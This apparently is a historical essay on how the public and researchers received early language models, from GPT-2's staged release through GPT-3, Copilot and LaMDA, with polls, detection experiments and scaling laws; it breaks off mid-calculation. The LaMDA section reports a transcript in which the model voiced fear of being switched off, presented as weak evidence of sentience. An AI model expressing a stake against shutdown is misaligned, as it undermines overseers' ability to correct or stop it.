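In its August report, OpenAI cited an earlier Cornell experiment in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The result made OpenAI more cautious. In November, the scores in the table made it less cautious, because the full model was barely more convincing than the version already released.

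OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

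Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on texts from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and found that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. By November, however, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse" in practice, only some talk of using the model for spam and phishing. It conceded that it could not know about every threat.

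The delay gave OpenAI only limited control. By August, more than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2. One programmer trained a full-size model and announced its release, then decided against it. Two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own version that month. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

Nine months with little apparent misuse do not prove that the February warning was baseless. The full model was unavailable for most of that time, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generators grew more reliable. The headlines were wrong about GPT-2, which was too erratic to spread lies on a massive scale without human help. OpenAI's own predictions about such models have proved more accurate. They included writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents as well as fake news and spam, though OpenAI gave no dates.

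### Games, bots and a code completer

Hobbyists began using the small versions of GPT-2 as soon as they were released. In the spring of 2019 Adam King opened Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type a sentence and have GPT-2 continue it. In July a programming tool called Deep TabNine used the model to complete lines of code, two years before GitHub's Copilot.

A blogger known as nostalgebraist, who worked in language technology, built a GPT-2 bot that wrote posts on Tumblr. GPT-2 produced 10 to 20 candidates for each post. A second network predicted how much readers would like each one, and a third program checked the tone. The bot soon published more than 5,000 posts. It discarded most of what GPT-2 wrote, as OpenAI had when choosing its own samples, but the bot's selection was automated.

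The most popular use of GPT-2 was a game, AI Dungeon 2. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, made it by training the full model further on text adventures, and released it in December 2019, a month after that model became available. Older text adventures accepted only the commands their designers had planned for, but in AI Dungeon a player could type anything and GPT-2 would write what happened next. Players shared their strangest sessions online, and part of the fun was that the model often lost track of characters and changed the subject. Millions of people eventually tried the game, and many of them must have used a large language model without ever hearing the term.

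### GPT-3, first act: a paper few people discussed

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post or press campaign. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had spent months generating poetry with GPT-2, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it "sunk almost without a trace" and met "remarkably little interest from researchers". Gwern was among the few to treat it as a major event, and complained that standard tests did not show how inventive the model's writing was.

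The most careful criticism of GPT-3 came from nostalgebraist (2020), who liked these models. *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* argued that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". Researchers had already gone from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and 17 billion, and 175 billion was the next step. He argued that GPT-2 had mattered because it showed what size could do when few people knew, but that by 2020 "everyone knows".

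His second complaint was about few-shot learning, which the paper presented as GPT-3's main novelty. Instead of training the model on a task, a user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, such as three countries with their capitals, and then the question. If GPT-3 really learned from such examples, more of them should improve its answers. On one graph, for a set of language tests called SuperGLUE, nostalgebraist found that scores jumped between no examples and one, then stayed almost flat. GPT-3 also scored below smaller models that researchers had trained specifically for those tests.

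The arithmetic experiments also puzzled him. OpenAI had given GPT-3 as many as 50 solved sums before asking a new one. He saw two explanations for the correct answers. The model might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case the examples taught it almost nothing. Or it might have a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, which would be "wild" in a program trained only to predict text. To separate the two, he proposed inventing a fake arithmetic in which the symbols mean something else and seeing whether GPT-3 could learn it. He was more impressed by an experiment that the paper described only briefly. OpenAI told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". It handled all six invented words that OpenAI tried.

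Readers of the forum LessWrong disputed nearly all of this in the comments on nostalgebraist's post. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that the GPT-2 team had predicted that larger models would have more general abilities and had now confirmed this. Another commenter had thought language models would probably keep improving with size but had not quite believed it "deep down", and now moved from about 60% to 90% confidence. Gwern was ruder and compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the stereotypical unreasonable referee of a scientific paper.

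A commenter called dxu gave the most substantial reply, noting that scores on several tests had stayed level or fluctuated as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then jumped at 175 billion. A flat line might therefore mean that a model was still too small, not that the method had reached its limit. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again, saw only random variation from too little data, and declined to argue further. The published curves could not settle the disagreement, which would have required testing a larger model.

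Much of the disagreement came from how each side regarded GPT-2. nostalgebraist had used it daily and already believed that it understood a great deal about language. He felt like a dog owner reading a clumsy study of whether dogs have empathy, and was waiting for evidence that GPT-3 was more than "my old, goofy friend with another lovely makeover". His appraisal of the paper was defensible, and he has since stood by most of it, but he wrongly expected that people would always prefer training a model on their own task to prompting one. Nearly everyone now uses language models by prompting them. He later admitted that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 "blindsided" him, because he had assumed that nobody would treat prompting as a practical method.

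### GPT-3, second act: access and excitement

At first only a few companies and researchers could use the API, including the study-card company Quizlet and Janelle Shane, who had generated the paint colour names, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*. In July OpenAI sent out more invitations, and within days people were posting many examples on Twitter. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, wrote, "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future."

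MIT Technology Review collected several examples of people's experiments with GPT-3 and reactions to it in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Mario Klingemann, the artist who had tried to keep dogs out of DeepDream's images, gave GPT-3 a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It". It wrote a story about Londoners on Twitter in a fair imitation of Jerome's style. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, typed "a button that looks like a watermelon" and got the code for one. John Carmack, who had written much of the video game Doom, said he felt "a slight shiver" at the discovery that the model could program.

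GPT-3 had not changed since May, but people could now ask it for things they cared about, and they learned more from seeing it make a watermelon button than from a table of test scores. The demonstrations were still a poor sample, because their makers chose what to post and failures were less interesting to share. Synced (2020) reported that Jerome Pesenti, head of AI at Facebook, had attacked a GPT-3 tweet generator that produced offensive remarks when given single words such as "Jews" and "women".

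OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also tried to calm the excitement, tweeting in July, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He noted that the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes", but in the same tweet he predicted that AI would change the world and called GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse". He was right both to lower expectations of the current system and to raise them for later ones. In *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*, Rao observed that many researchers, Rao included, had put "GPT-3" and "hype" in the same tweet to contain expectations. Rao also noted that GPT-3 had gone viral "at least in Tech Twitter", a much smaller group than the general public.

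### The Guardian essay

In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write a self-help post for a blog. It reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and most readers did not suspect that a machine had written it. The Guardian then worked with him on an opinion piece, which it published on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?"

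The newspaper had asked for about 500 words in simple language on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and supplied an opening in which the writer introduces itself as an artificial intelligence. Porr ran the request, and GPT-3 produced eight essays. The editors took what they considered the best parts of each, cut lines, rearranged paragraphs and ended up with a little over 1,100 words, according to TechTalks (2020). If each essay was about 500 words long, as requested, the editors kept roughly a quarter of the output.

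The Guardian explained all this in a note below the article and said that editing it had taken less time than editing many human contributors' work. Critics thought the note contradicted the headline. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, called the piece "an absolute joke" and wanted to see the eight originals. The science writer Martin Robbins likened the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming the spammers had composed Hamlet. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed out that without the originals nobody could tell how much of the essay's coherence came from the model and how much from the editors.

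That objection was justified, and the newspaper could have answered it by publishing the eight texts. But the comparison with spam went too far, because GPT-3 had written new sentences on an assigned subject, and readers in the GPT-3 paper's experiment could barely tell the model's news articles from human ones. The Guardian soon printed a reply by the lawyer Albert Fox Cahn, who called GPT-3 "quite impressive" but useless without human input and editing.

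Laura Smith, an editor at California magazine, read the Guardian essay and feared for her profession. She then tried GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a game that by then gave the public access to the otherwise restricted model. When she described a young woman crying on a park bench and an old man sitting down beside her, the program had the man say he was sorry about her sister, who had been very sick. Smith was impressed, but the story soon went in circles and contradicted itself, with a character in a full body cast turning around to look behind him. An afternoon of using GPT-3 this way taught a reader more about it than the Guardian essay could.

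### The scholars' doubts

Some researchers thought the argument about quality missed the point. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a language model cannot learn meaning, however well it writes. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, and a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. They reasoned that such a system is given the words but not the intentions or the world the words are about, so it has no way to learn the relation between them.

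Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks for help, with only some sticks for defence. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and, in their view, cannot give useful advice.

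The paper won an award at its conference and set off a long discussion, which *To Dissect an Octopus* tried to sort out. One reply is that people write about bears, sticks and what happens when someone hits a bear with a stick, so text contains some information about the world. A program that has to predict a great deal of text may therefore do best by building an internal model of what the text describes. Defenders of the paper's argument can answer that such a model still has no connection to real bears.

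Part of the dispute is about how to define meaning. If meaning requires a link to intentions outside the text, then no output, however good, can prove that a text predictor has it. But Bender and Koller also used the octopus to suggest that a text predictor would fail in new situations, which is a claim about behaviour. Later systems give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against that claim. They do not refute the argument in principle, because companies also train them on human judgements of their answers, and often on images, so they fall outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model.

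Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, looked for failures in GPT-3. Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of neural networks, had asked OpenAI for access several times without success, so an acquaintance who had it ran the tests. One prompt described a thirsty person with a cold who had accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued: "You drink it. You are now dead." In another test, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

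The failures were real, and they corrected the impression that Twitter had given. But Marcus and Davis had looked for mistakes, much as enthusiasts had looked for successes, so neither collection measured how often GPT-3 was right. Their critics also objected that the prompts read like the start of a murder mystery or a joke, and that GPT-3 had continued them accordingly. Gwern made the general point that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Some evidence for this came from the LessWrong discussion. GPT-3 had done badly on a test that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and a user named Matt Brockman closed half the gap between it and specially trained models just by rewriting the prompt.

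The best-known criticism focused more on whether developers should keep enlarging models than on what the models could do. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They warned that training used a great deal of energy, that models would pick up prejudices from text collected from the web, and that readers would mistake fluent output for the work of a mind. They wanted developers to weigh the costs first, choose and document their data more carefully, and pursue research "beyond ever larger language models".

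The paper became famous before it was published. Sánchez García and Gasser recount in *Stochastic Parrots* that the researchers submitted it in October 2020. Google, where Timnit Gebru helped lead an AI ethics team, asked them to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. In December Gebru lost her job. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. Many people therefore heard of large language models through a story about corporate censorship.

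Yoav Goldberg, who had answered Karpathy in 2015, replied to this paper too. He thought it wrongly focused on model size, because a small model trained on prejudiced text is also prejudiced, and that it left out the benefits of large models. His objection to the focus on size is fair for bias but weaker for energy use, where size plainly matters. The phrase "stochastic parrot" misled any readers who took it as a forecast that larger models would only produce smoother nonsense. The paper's warning that people would imagine a mind behind the text came true within fifteen months.

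### Copilot and LaMDA

In June 2021, GitHub's Copilot gave programmers a language model they could use at work. They could check much of its output immediately by running the code. Many were delighted to type a comment and receive a working function. Others found within days that Copilot could reproduce a famous passage from the video game Quake III, including the swearing in its comments, and asked whether GitHub had any right to train on their code. That summer, researchers at New York University had Copilot complete 89 security-sensitive tasks and found weaknesses in about 40% of the resulting programs. These disputes over ownership and quality stayed mostly among programmers, though illustrators had similar ones about image generators a year later.

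The next text generator to make headlines around the world was LaMDA, an experimental Google conversation model that the public could not use. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing it for offensive language and became convinced that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. The Washington Post published his story on 11 June 2022. Lemoine released a transcript in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being switched off, which they compared to death.

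Google replied that its specialists had reviewed Lemoine's claims and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave for breaking confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. Most researchers who commented agreed with Google about LaMDA. Marcus called the claims "nonsense on stilts", and Bender told the Post that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-written words.

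The transcript was weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had joined several conversations together and edited the questions, though he said he had not edited the answers. He had also asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A model trained to continue a conversation plausibly is likely to answer such a question as if its premise were true. Janelle Shane tested this tendency in GPT-3 by interviewing it as though it were a squirrel, and it replied that being a squirrel was very exciting.

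Lemoine nevertheless had reason to be impressed by LaMDA. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who rejected the claim of sentience, had written in The Economist days earlier that he felt the ground shift under his feet when he talked to it. Newspaper readers could not talk to LaMDA themselves, so they had to rely on one man's account or the other's. ChatGPT first let them hold such a conversation five months later.

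## What did surveys and detection tests show about the public by the end of 2022?

By the end of 2022 most Americans had heard of artificial intelligence, but a majority had heard nothing about programs that write news articles or turn typed words into pictures. Yet experiments since 2020 had shown that ordinary readers could barely tell some of this output from human work. The polls mainly measure awareness. The experiments test whether people can tell where a short text came from, and a person can guess wrongly without having any opinion of the system that wrote it.

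### Polls before and after ChatGPT

The longest comparison comes from the Monmouth University Polling Institute, which put the same questions to 1,005 people in April 2015 and 805 in late January 2023. The first poll was a month before Karpathy's essay and the second was eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The pollsters described AI as the ability of computers to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans, then asked how much people had read or heard about recent developments. In 2015, 12% answered "a lot" and 35% "nothing at all". In 2023, 35% answered "a lot" and 13% "nothing at all". Among adults under 35, the share answering "a lot" rose from 12% to 45%.

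The increase is much larger than the 2023 poll's margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, but two polls eight years apart cannot show when it happened. Part of it may have come in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch and part years earlier, when people were reading about voice assistants and self-driving cars. The question also covered those technologies, so it did not measure awareness of generative models specifically.

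In 2023 Monmouth also asked whether people had heard about AI products, "such as ChatGPT", that can hold conversations and write entire essays from a few prompts, and 60% said yes. YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about ChatGPT itself between 24 and 27 January. Only 46% had heard of it, including 13% who had heard a lot. About 6% had used it, and another 17% had seen text it produced for someone else.

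Wording probably accounts for much of the 14-point gap between the two polls. YouGov's question required people to recognise the name ChatGPT. Monmouth described a kind of product and gave ChatGPT as an example, so people who had read about essay-writing software but forgotten its name could truthfully say yes. Timing does not explain the gap, because the polls overlapped by two days, and chance is unlikely to, because the two margins of error combine to only about 7 points.

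The methods also differed. Monmouth interviewed people by telephone, reaching most of them by dialling random numbers, and some may have said yes to avoid admitting ignorance. YouGov's respondents were volunteers from its panel who chose an answer on a screen, and it weighted the answers to match the adult population. Nobody tested these explanations separately. The surveys suggest that about half of American adults had heard of ChatGPT two months after its launch, but they don't support a more precise estimate.

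Pew Research Center (2023) had a much larger sample and asked earlier. It surveyed 11,004 American adults online from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT opened. Pew recruits its panel through random sampling, now by post, and gives tablets to members without internet access. This avoids relying on volunteers, but the overall response rate was only 4% after accounting for everyone who declined or dropped out.

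Pew asked 5,511 of these people how much they had heard about using AI to write news articles, and 66% had heard nothing. It asked the other 5,493 about AI that produces images from typed keywords, and 55% had heard nothing. AI image generation was probably better known because DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been attracting attention for months, while ChatGPT was new. Pew then asked how much of an advance each use was. The table compares the two generative uses with three others from the same survey.

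| Use of AI | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing | Called it a major advance (everyone asked) | Called it a major advance (those who had heard of it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing news articles | 8% | 25% | 66% | 10% | 16% |
| Producing images from keywords | 15% | 29% | 55% | 20% | 31% |
| Performing parts of surgery with robots | 9% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 56% |
| Predicting extreme weather | 8% | 39% | 53% | 38% | 50% |
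| Predicting the structure of proteins | 3% | 18% | 79% | 33% | 59% |

The percentages in the last column come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* and cover only people who had already heard of the technology. A third of people had heard of AI that writes news, and 16% of that third called it a major advance, which is about 5% of everyone surveyed. Among everyone surveyed, 10% called it a major advance, so roughly half of them had first heard of it from the survey. Prior awareness of image generation went with a better opinion of it. About 12% of those who had heard nothing about it called it a major advance, compared with 31% of those who had heard something.

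These answers are a poor guide to what people thought the programs could do. Pew asked about an advance "for the news media" and "for the visual arts", and someone impressed by ChatGPT's writing could still expect it to make newspapers worse. In Monmouth's poll, 78% said it would be a bad thing if AI wrote news articles. Pew's awareness figure for text may also be too low, because the question named no product. A parent who knew ChatGPT only as a way to cheat on homework could fairly say they had heard nothing about AI in journalism.

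Monmouth came closer to asking what people anticipated. It asked whether AI would ever write entire news articles, and 72% expected this while 24% did not. The question gave no date, so yes was an easy prediction. OpenAI had published complete, if short, articles by GPT-3 in 2020, so the 24% were ruling out something that had already happened.

People who say they have heard "a lot" about AI may still know little about it. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) compared how much Pew's respondents said they had heard about AI in general with their answers to six multiple-choice questions on which everyday products use it, such as spam filters and music recommendations. Of the 26% who said they had heard a lot, 47% got all six right, compared with 4% of those who said they had heard nothing. What people said they had heard therefore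 gave some indication of what they knew, but none of the questions covered using AI to write essays or make pictures.

In the December survey, men were more than twice as likely as women to have heard a lot about AI (37% and 17%), and people with postgraduate degrees were almost twice as likely as those who had not gone beyond high school (37% and 19%). Among adults under 30, 33% had heard a lot about AI, and this rose to 62% in a later Pew survey, according to Search Engine Journal. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites Pew's finding that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

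### News coverage and Twitter

Counts of articles and tweets show how much the public could read about AI, which polls of what people remember hearing don't measure. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although they reported a tenfold increase in their abstract.

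Before the launch, the search found on average about seven articles per site each month. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months, while BuzzFeed's coverage was already substantial and merely tripled. A person's chance of reading about AI in the autumn of 2022 therefore depended heavily on where they got their news.

The true increase may have been smaller. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and left out newspapers behind paywalls, such as The New York Times, which had covered AI for years. Earlier researchers had found rapid growth in AI coverage from around 2014 to 2016, and one team thought it peaked in 2018. ChatGPT therefore brought AI to sites that had mostly ignored it, although other outlets were already covering it.

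The content of the coverage changed too. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people independently classify 200 sentences about danger from each half of the year. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences before the launch (35% by one count and 31% by the other) and in about two thirds afterwards. Image generators took up a smaller share of the discussion, although they were no less capable than before.

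Coverage of AI also grew in Switzerland, where the proportion of news articles mentioning it tripled, according to *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also asked 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023 how acceptable it was for AI to make or assist with various decisions. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%. Two surveys cannot prove that the publicity caused this rise, but approval of AI did not increase as awareness grew.

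*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) covers about 3.07 million English tweets from 1.08 million users that named a generative AI tool between January 2019 and 26 March 2023. It excludes automated accounts and tweets that used a tool's name in another sense. The last column of the table shows the paper's tweet count for each system divided by the number of days from the release date the paper gives to 26 March 2023.

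| System | Release date used in the study | Tweets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 30,397 | 20 |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
| DALL-E and DALL-E 2 | 5 January 2021 | 244,373 | 300 |
| Midjourney | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | 950 |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,070 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 |

The daily averages are somewhat inflated for the newer systems, because people tweet most about a product when it is new. Even so, ChatGPT collected more than seven times as many tweets in four months as GPT-3 had in nearly three years, and some of GPT-3's tweets date from after ChatGPT's launch. The "GPT-2 panic" of 2019 drew very few tweets by comparison.

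Searching for product names finds only people who already know the names, so Miyazaki and colleagues also searched a random 10% of all tweets from May 2020 to April 2023 for English ones with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. The number of people posting such tweets each week stayed about level until December 2022 and then rose quickly. The excitement over GPT-3 in July 2020 and over image generators in the summer of 2022 produced no lasting increase. Twitter users are not typical of the public, and people who add #AI to a tweet are often promoting something, as many were with cryptocurrencies after ChatGPT's launch. But a large earlier rise among everybody else is unlikely, because even this group, which is so interested in technology, did not show one.

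People in many occupations took an interest in generative AI. Lawyers, teachers and salespeople each made up a larger share of the users tweeting about it than of Twitter users in general. People in most occupations wrote more positively about the tools than about other subjects. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, mainly because companies had trained image generators on their work without asking.

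### Telling machine text from human text

While few people were hearing about language models, researchers were testing how well readers could recognise their output. The best-known test is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. OpenAI showed GPT-3 three real news articles as examples, then gave it the headlines and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site Newser and had it write a new article of about 200 words for each. GPT-3 produced five versions of each article, and a program kept the one closest in length to the original. Because nobody picked the best-written version, this was a fairer sample than the unicorn story or the Guardian essay.

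OpenAI recruited about 80 Americans and excluded nine for failing a check. Each read 25 articles, about half of them real, and rated them on a scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". They were right 52% of the time, not counting "I don't know" answers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 54%, so they may have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

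A result near 50% could also mean that the participants were not paying attention. To check this, OpenAI gave another group articles by a deliberately bad model, and that group was right 86% of the time. For groups that read articles by smaller versions of GPT-3, accuracy was 76% with the smallest version, which had 125 million parameters, and 55% with one that had 13 billion, though it did not fall at every step in between. Participants spent more time on articles by larger models but were less accurate.

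Accuracy varied widely between articles. Only 12% of readers recognised GPT-3's report of a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. Its easiest article to spot, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's clothes at awards ceremonies, repeated "You can change your mind" and quoted Phoenix arguing with himself about a tuxedo, yet only 61% of readers identified it correctly.

OpenAI had tested its own product, but *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reported an independent test. It recruited 780 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each read five stories, news articles or recipes of a little over 100 words. Half had to tell human writing from GPT-2's, and half from GPT-3's. The first group was right 57.9% of the time and the second 49.9% (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62%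 with GPT-2 to 48% with GPT-3.

Clark and colleagues also asked people to explain their answers, which gives rare evidence of how the public judged language models at the time. They analysed 150 explanations from people who had read GPT-3's texts. Nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only a quarter concerned what the text meant. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 made few mistakes of form, and its errors were mostly of fact or logic. One participant wrote that AI "usually" has terrible grammar. Another decided that a human must have written GPT-3's story about a pirate, because a machine would not understand the pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son.

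A few participants said they could no longer tell what a human had written, but most of those who commented on machines' abilities underestimated them. In the GPT-3 group, about two thirds of guesses were "human", although GPT-3 had written half of the texts. Participants were also no less confident when they did no better than chance. About half of their answers were "definitely", whether they were reading GPT-2 or GPT-3.

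Short lessons helped people only slightly in telling GPT-3's text from human writing. Clark and colleagues gave 1,170 new participants one of three lessons. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after comparing human and machine texts side by side, and 55% after three practice rounds with the right answers explained. The practice rounds helped most with stories, perhaps because they showed people that a machine could write one.

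These readers were judging very short texts in a hurry, and at $1.25 for the task they had little reason to read closely. Clark and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which trained readers recognised text from a version of GPT-2 71.4% of the time. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a review of research on these models, reports that people do better with longer passages, although OpenAI's readers did no better when GPT-3's articles grew to about 500 words. The same review describes a test in which graduate students in AI had to find the point where a model about the size of GPT-2 had taken over from a human writer. They found the right place 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

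Software was often better than people at recognising machine-written text. In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers* (2020), a program trained to recognise headlines by GPT-2 got 85.7% of them right, around 35% better than human readers. The headlines therefore contained clues to their origin that people missed or did not know how to interpret.

AI could imitate short human texts well at least two and a half years before Pew found that two thirds of Americans had heard nothing about AI news writing, so poor output cannot be the whole reason for the public's late attention. But readers' failure to recognise GPT-3's articles does not show that the articles were accurate. GPT-3 invented the quotations and events in them, and readers could not check these because OpenAI had told them not to look anything up.

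### Faces and poems

People did no better at spotting generated faces than at spotting GPT-3's articles. The psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid published the standard experiment in February 2022. They mixed 400 photographs of real people with 400 faces made by StyleGAN2, the improved version of NVIDIA's face generator. Each of 315 participants judged 128 of the images, and on average they were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Another 219 people first learned about typical flaws, much as CNN had told its readers to look for odd teeth and missing earrings. They were also told after each answer whether it was right, and their accuracy reached 59%.

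In a third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, without having to say which were real. On average, they rated the artificial faces about 8% more trustworthy. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* attributes one explanation to Miller and colleagues: generated faces are more average than real ones and therefore seem more familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for a sign that the face is real.

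StyleGAN2 dates from December 2019, more than two years before the experiment appeared. It fooled people more completely than GPT-2 did, but the version in the experiment could draw only faces, so a test of this kind reveals little about general ability. A convincing picture of a particular person is harder to make because viewers can compare it with someone they know. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer generators can now make such pictures too.

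Experiments with poems show how much detection can depend on whether a person has selected the machine's best work. Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink ran two experiments with 830 participants in all, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises under the title "AI vs. Maya Angelou". They had GPT-2 continue the opening lines of human poems, then asked people which poem in a pair came from the machine. Participants could tell when the poems were a random selection. When a person had first picked out GPT-2's best attempts, they could not reliably tell, as *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) also notes, and did about as well as the 50% expected from guessing.

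GPT-2 could occasionally produce a poem that passed as human, but a person had to pick it out from the rest. This made the model much more useful to a patient editor than to anyone who wanted a good poem at the first attempt. Mistakes are also easy to miss in poetry, especially in the shortest forms, because readers expect odd images and gaps in the sense. In a 2023 experiment with haiku, Japanese poems of 17 syllables, participants could not tell human from machine work and often took the best machine poems for human ones.

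Detection tests also reveal little about further progress once readers are guessing, because a better model cannot push their accuracy much lower. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read three poems by established poets and three by a language model that had been through a long poetry workshop. They judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems to be human-written. They were right 51% of the time, almost the same as OpenAI's readers in 2020, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because the materials and readers were different. A detection test could show that GPT-3 wrote more convincingly than GPT-2, but anyone who wanted to predict in 2020 how much further language models had to go needed other evidence.

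## Which signs pointed to more capable systems, and who read them that way?

People trying to predict what later models would do could compare generated pictures from successive years, measure how prediction error fell as models grew, look for skills the models hadn't been trained for, or try the models themselves. Staff at OpenAI and a few bloggers took this evidence most seriously, though they often disagreed about what followed from it.

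### Faces side by side

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) included four GAN-generated faces, one for each year from 2014 to 2017. The first was small, grey and blurred, and the last looked like a publicity photograph. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 contributors included Dario Amodei, who later worked on GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling laws.

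*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It warned that people could use generated images, text and audio to impersonate others online and to sway public opinion. By early 2023, when the five years ended, almost anyone could produce all three cheaply. It is much harder to establish how far they have swayed opinion.

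Brundage and colleagues also took the faces as an early sign of what AI might do elsewhere, but they cautioned readers not to expect much near-term progress on any particular task. They pointed out that large parts of robotics had hardly changed in a decade. Researchers often choose a task because it looks tractable, so the most popular tasks make the whole field look more promising than it is.

Anyone who extended the row of faces by a year would have predicted sharper faces, and StyleGAN produced them in December 2018. After that, the comparison could show little further progress because the faces already looked real. Nor could anyone use it to predict when a program would be able to draw what a person asked for, which took several more years and different methods.

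The report included a rule of thumb for guessing which tasks AI would master next. A task looked promising if there were many recorded examples of humans doing it successfully, if researchers could quickly see whether they were making progress, or if the solution needed no common sense or broad knowledge of the world. Essay writing clearly met the first condition but seemed to need a great deal of common sense, so the rule was inconclusive for text.

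### Prediction error and model size

Language researchers could track a measure called the loss. A language model assigns a probability p to each word or piece of a word in a test passage, based on the text before it. The loss is the average of −ln p over the passage, measured in units called nats. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and plotted the loss of each. When a model had enough text and training time, its loss closely followed a power law,

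L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of it. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The researchers could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

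The paper came out in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and a reader could have used it to work out what a much larger model would achieve. For GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 = 58,667^0.076 ≈ 2.30 nats.

For a model with 175 billion parameters it gives

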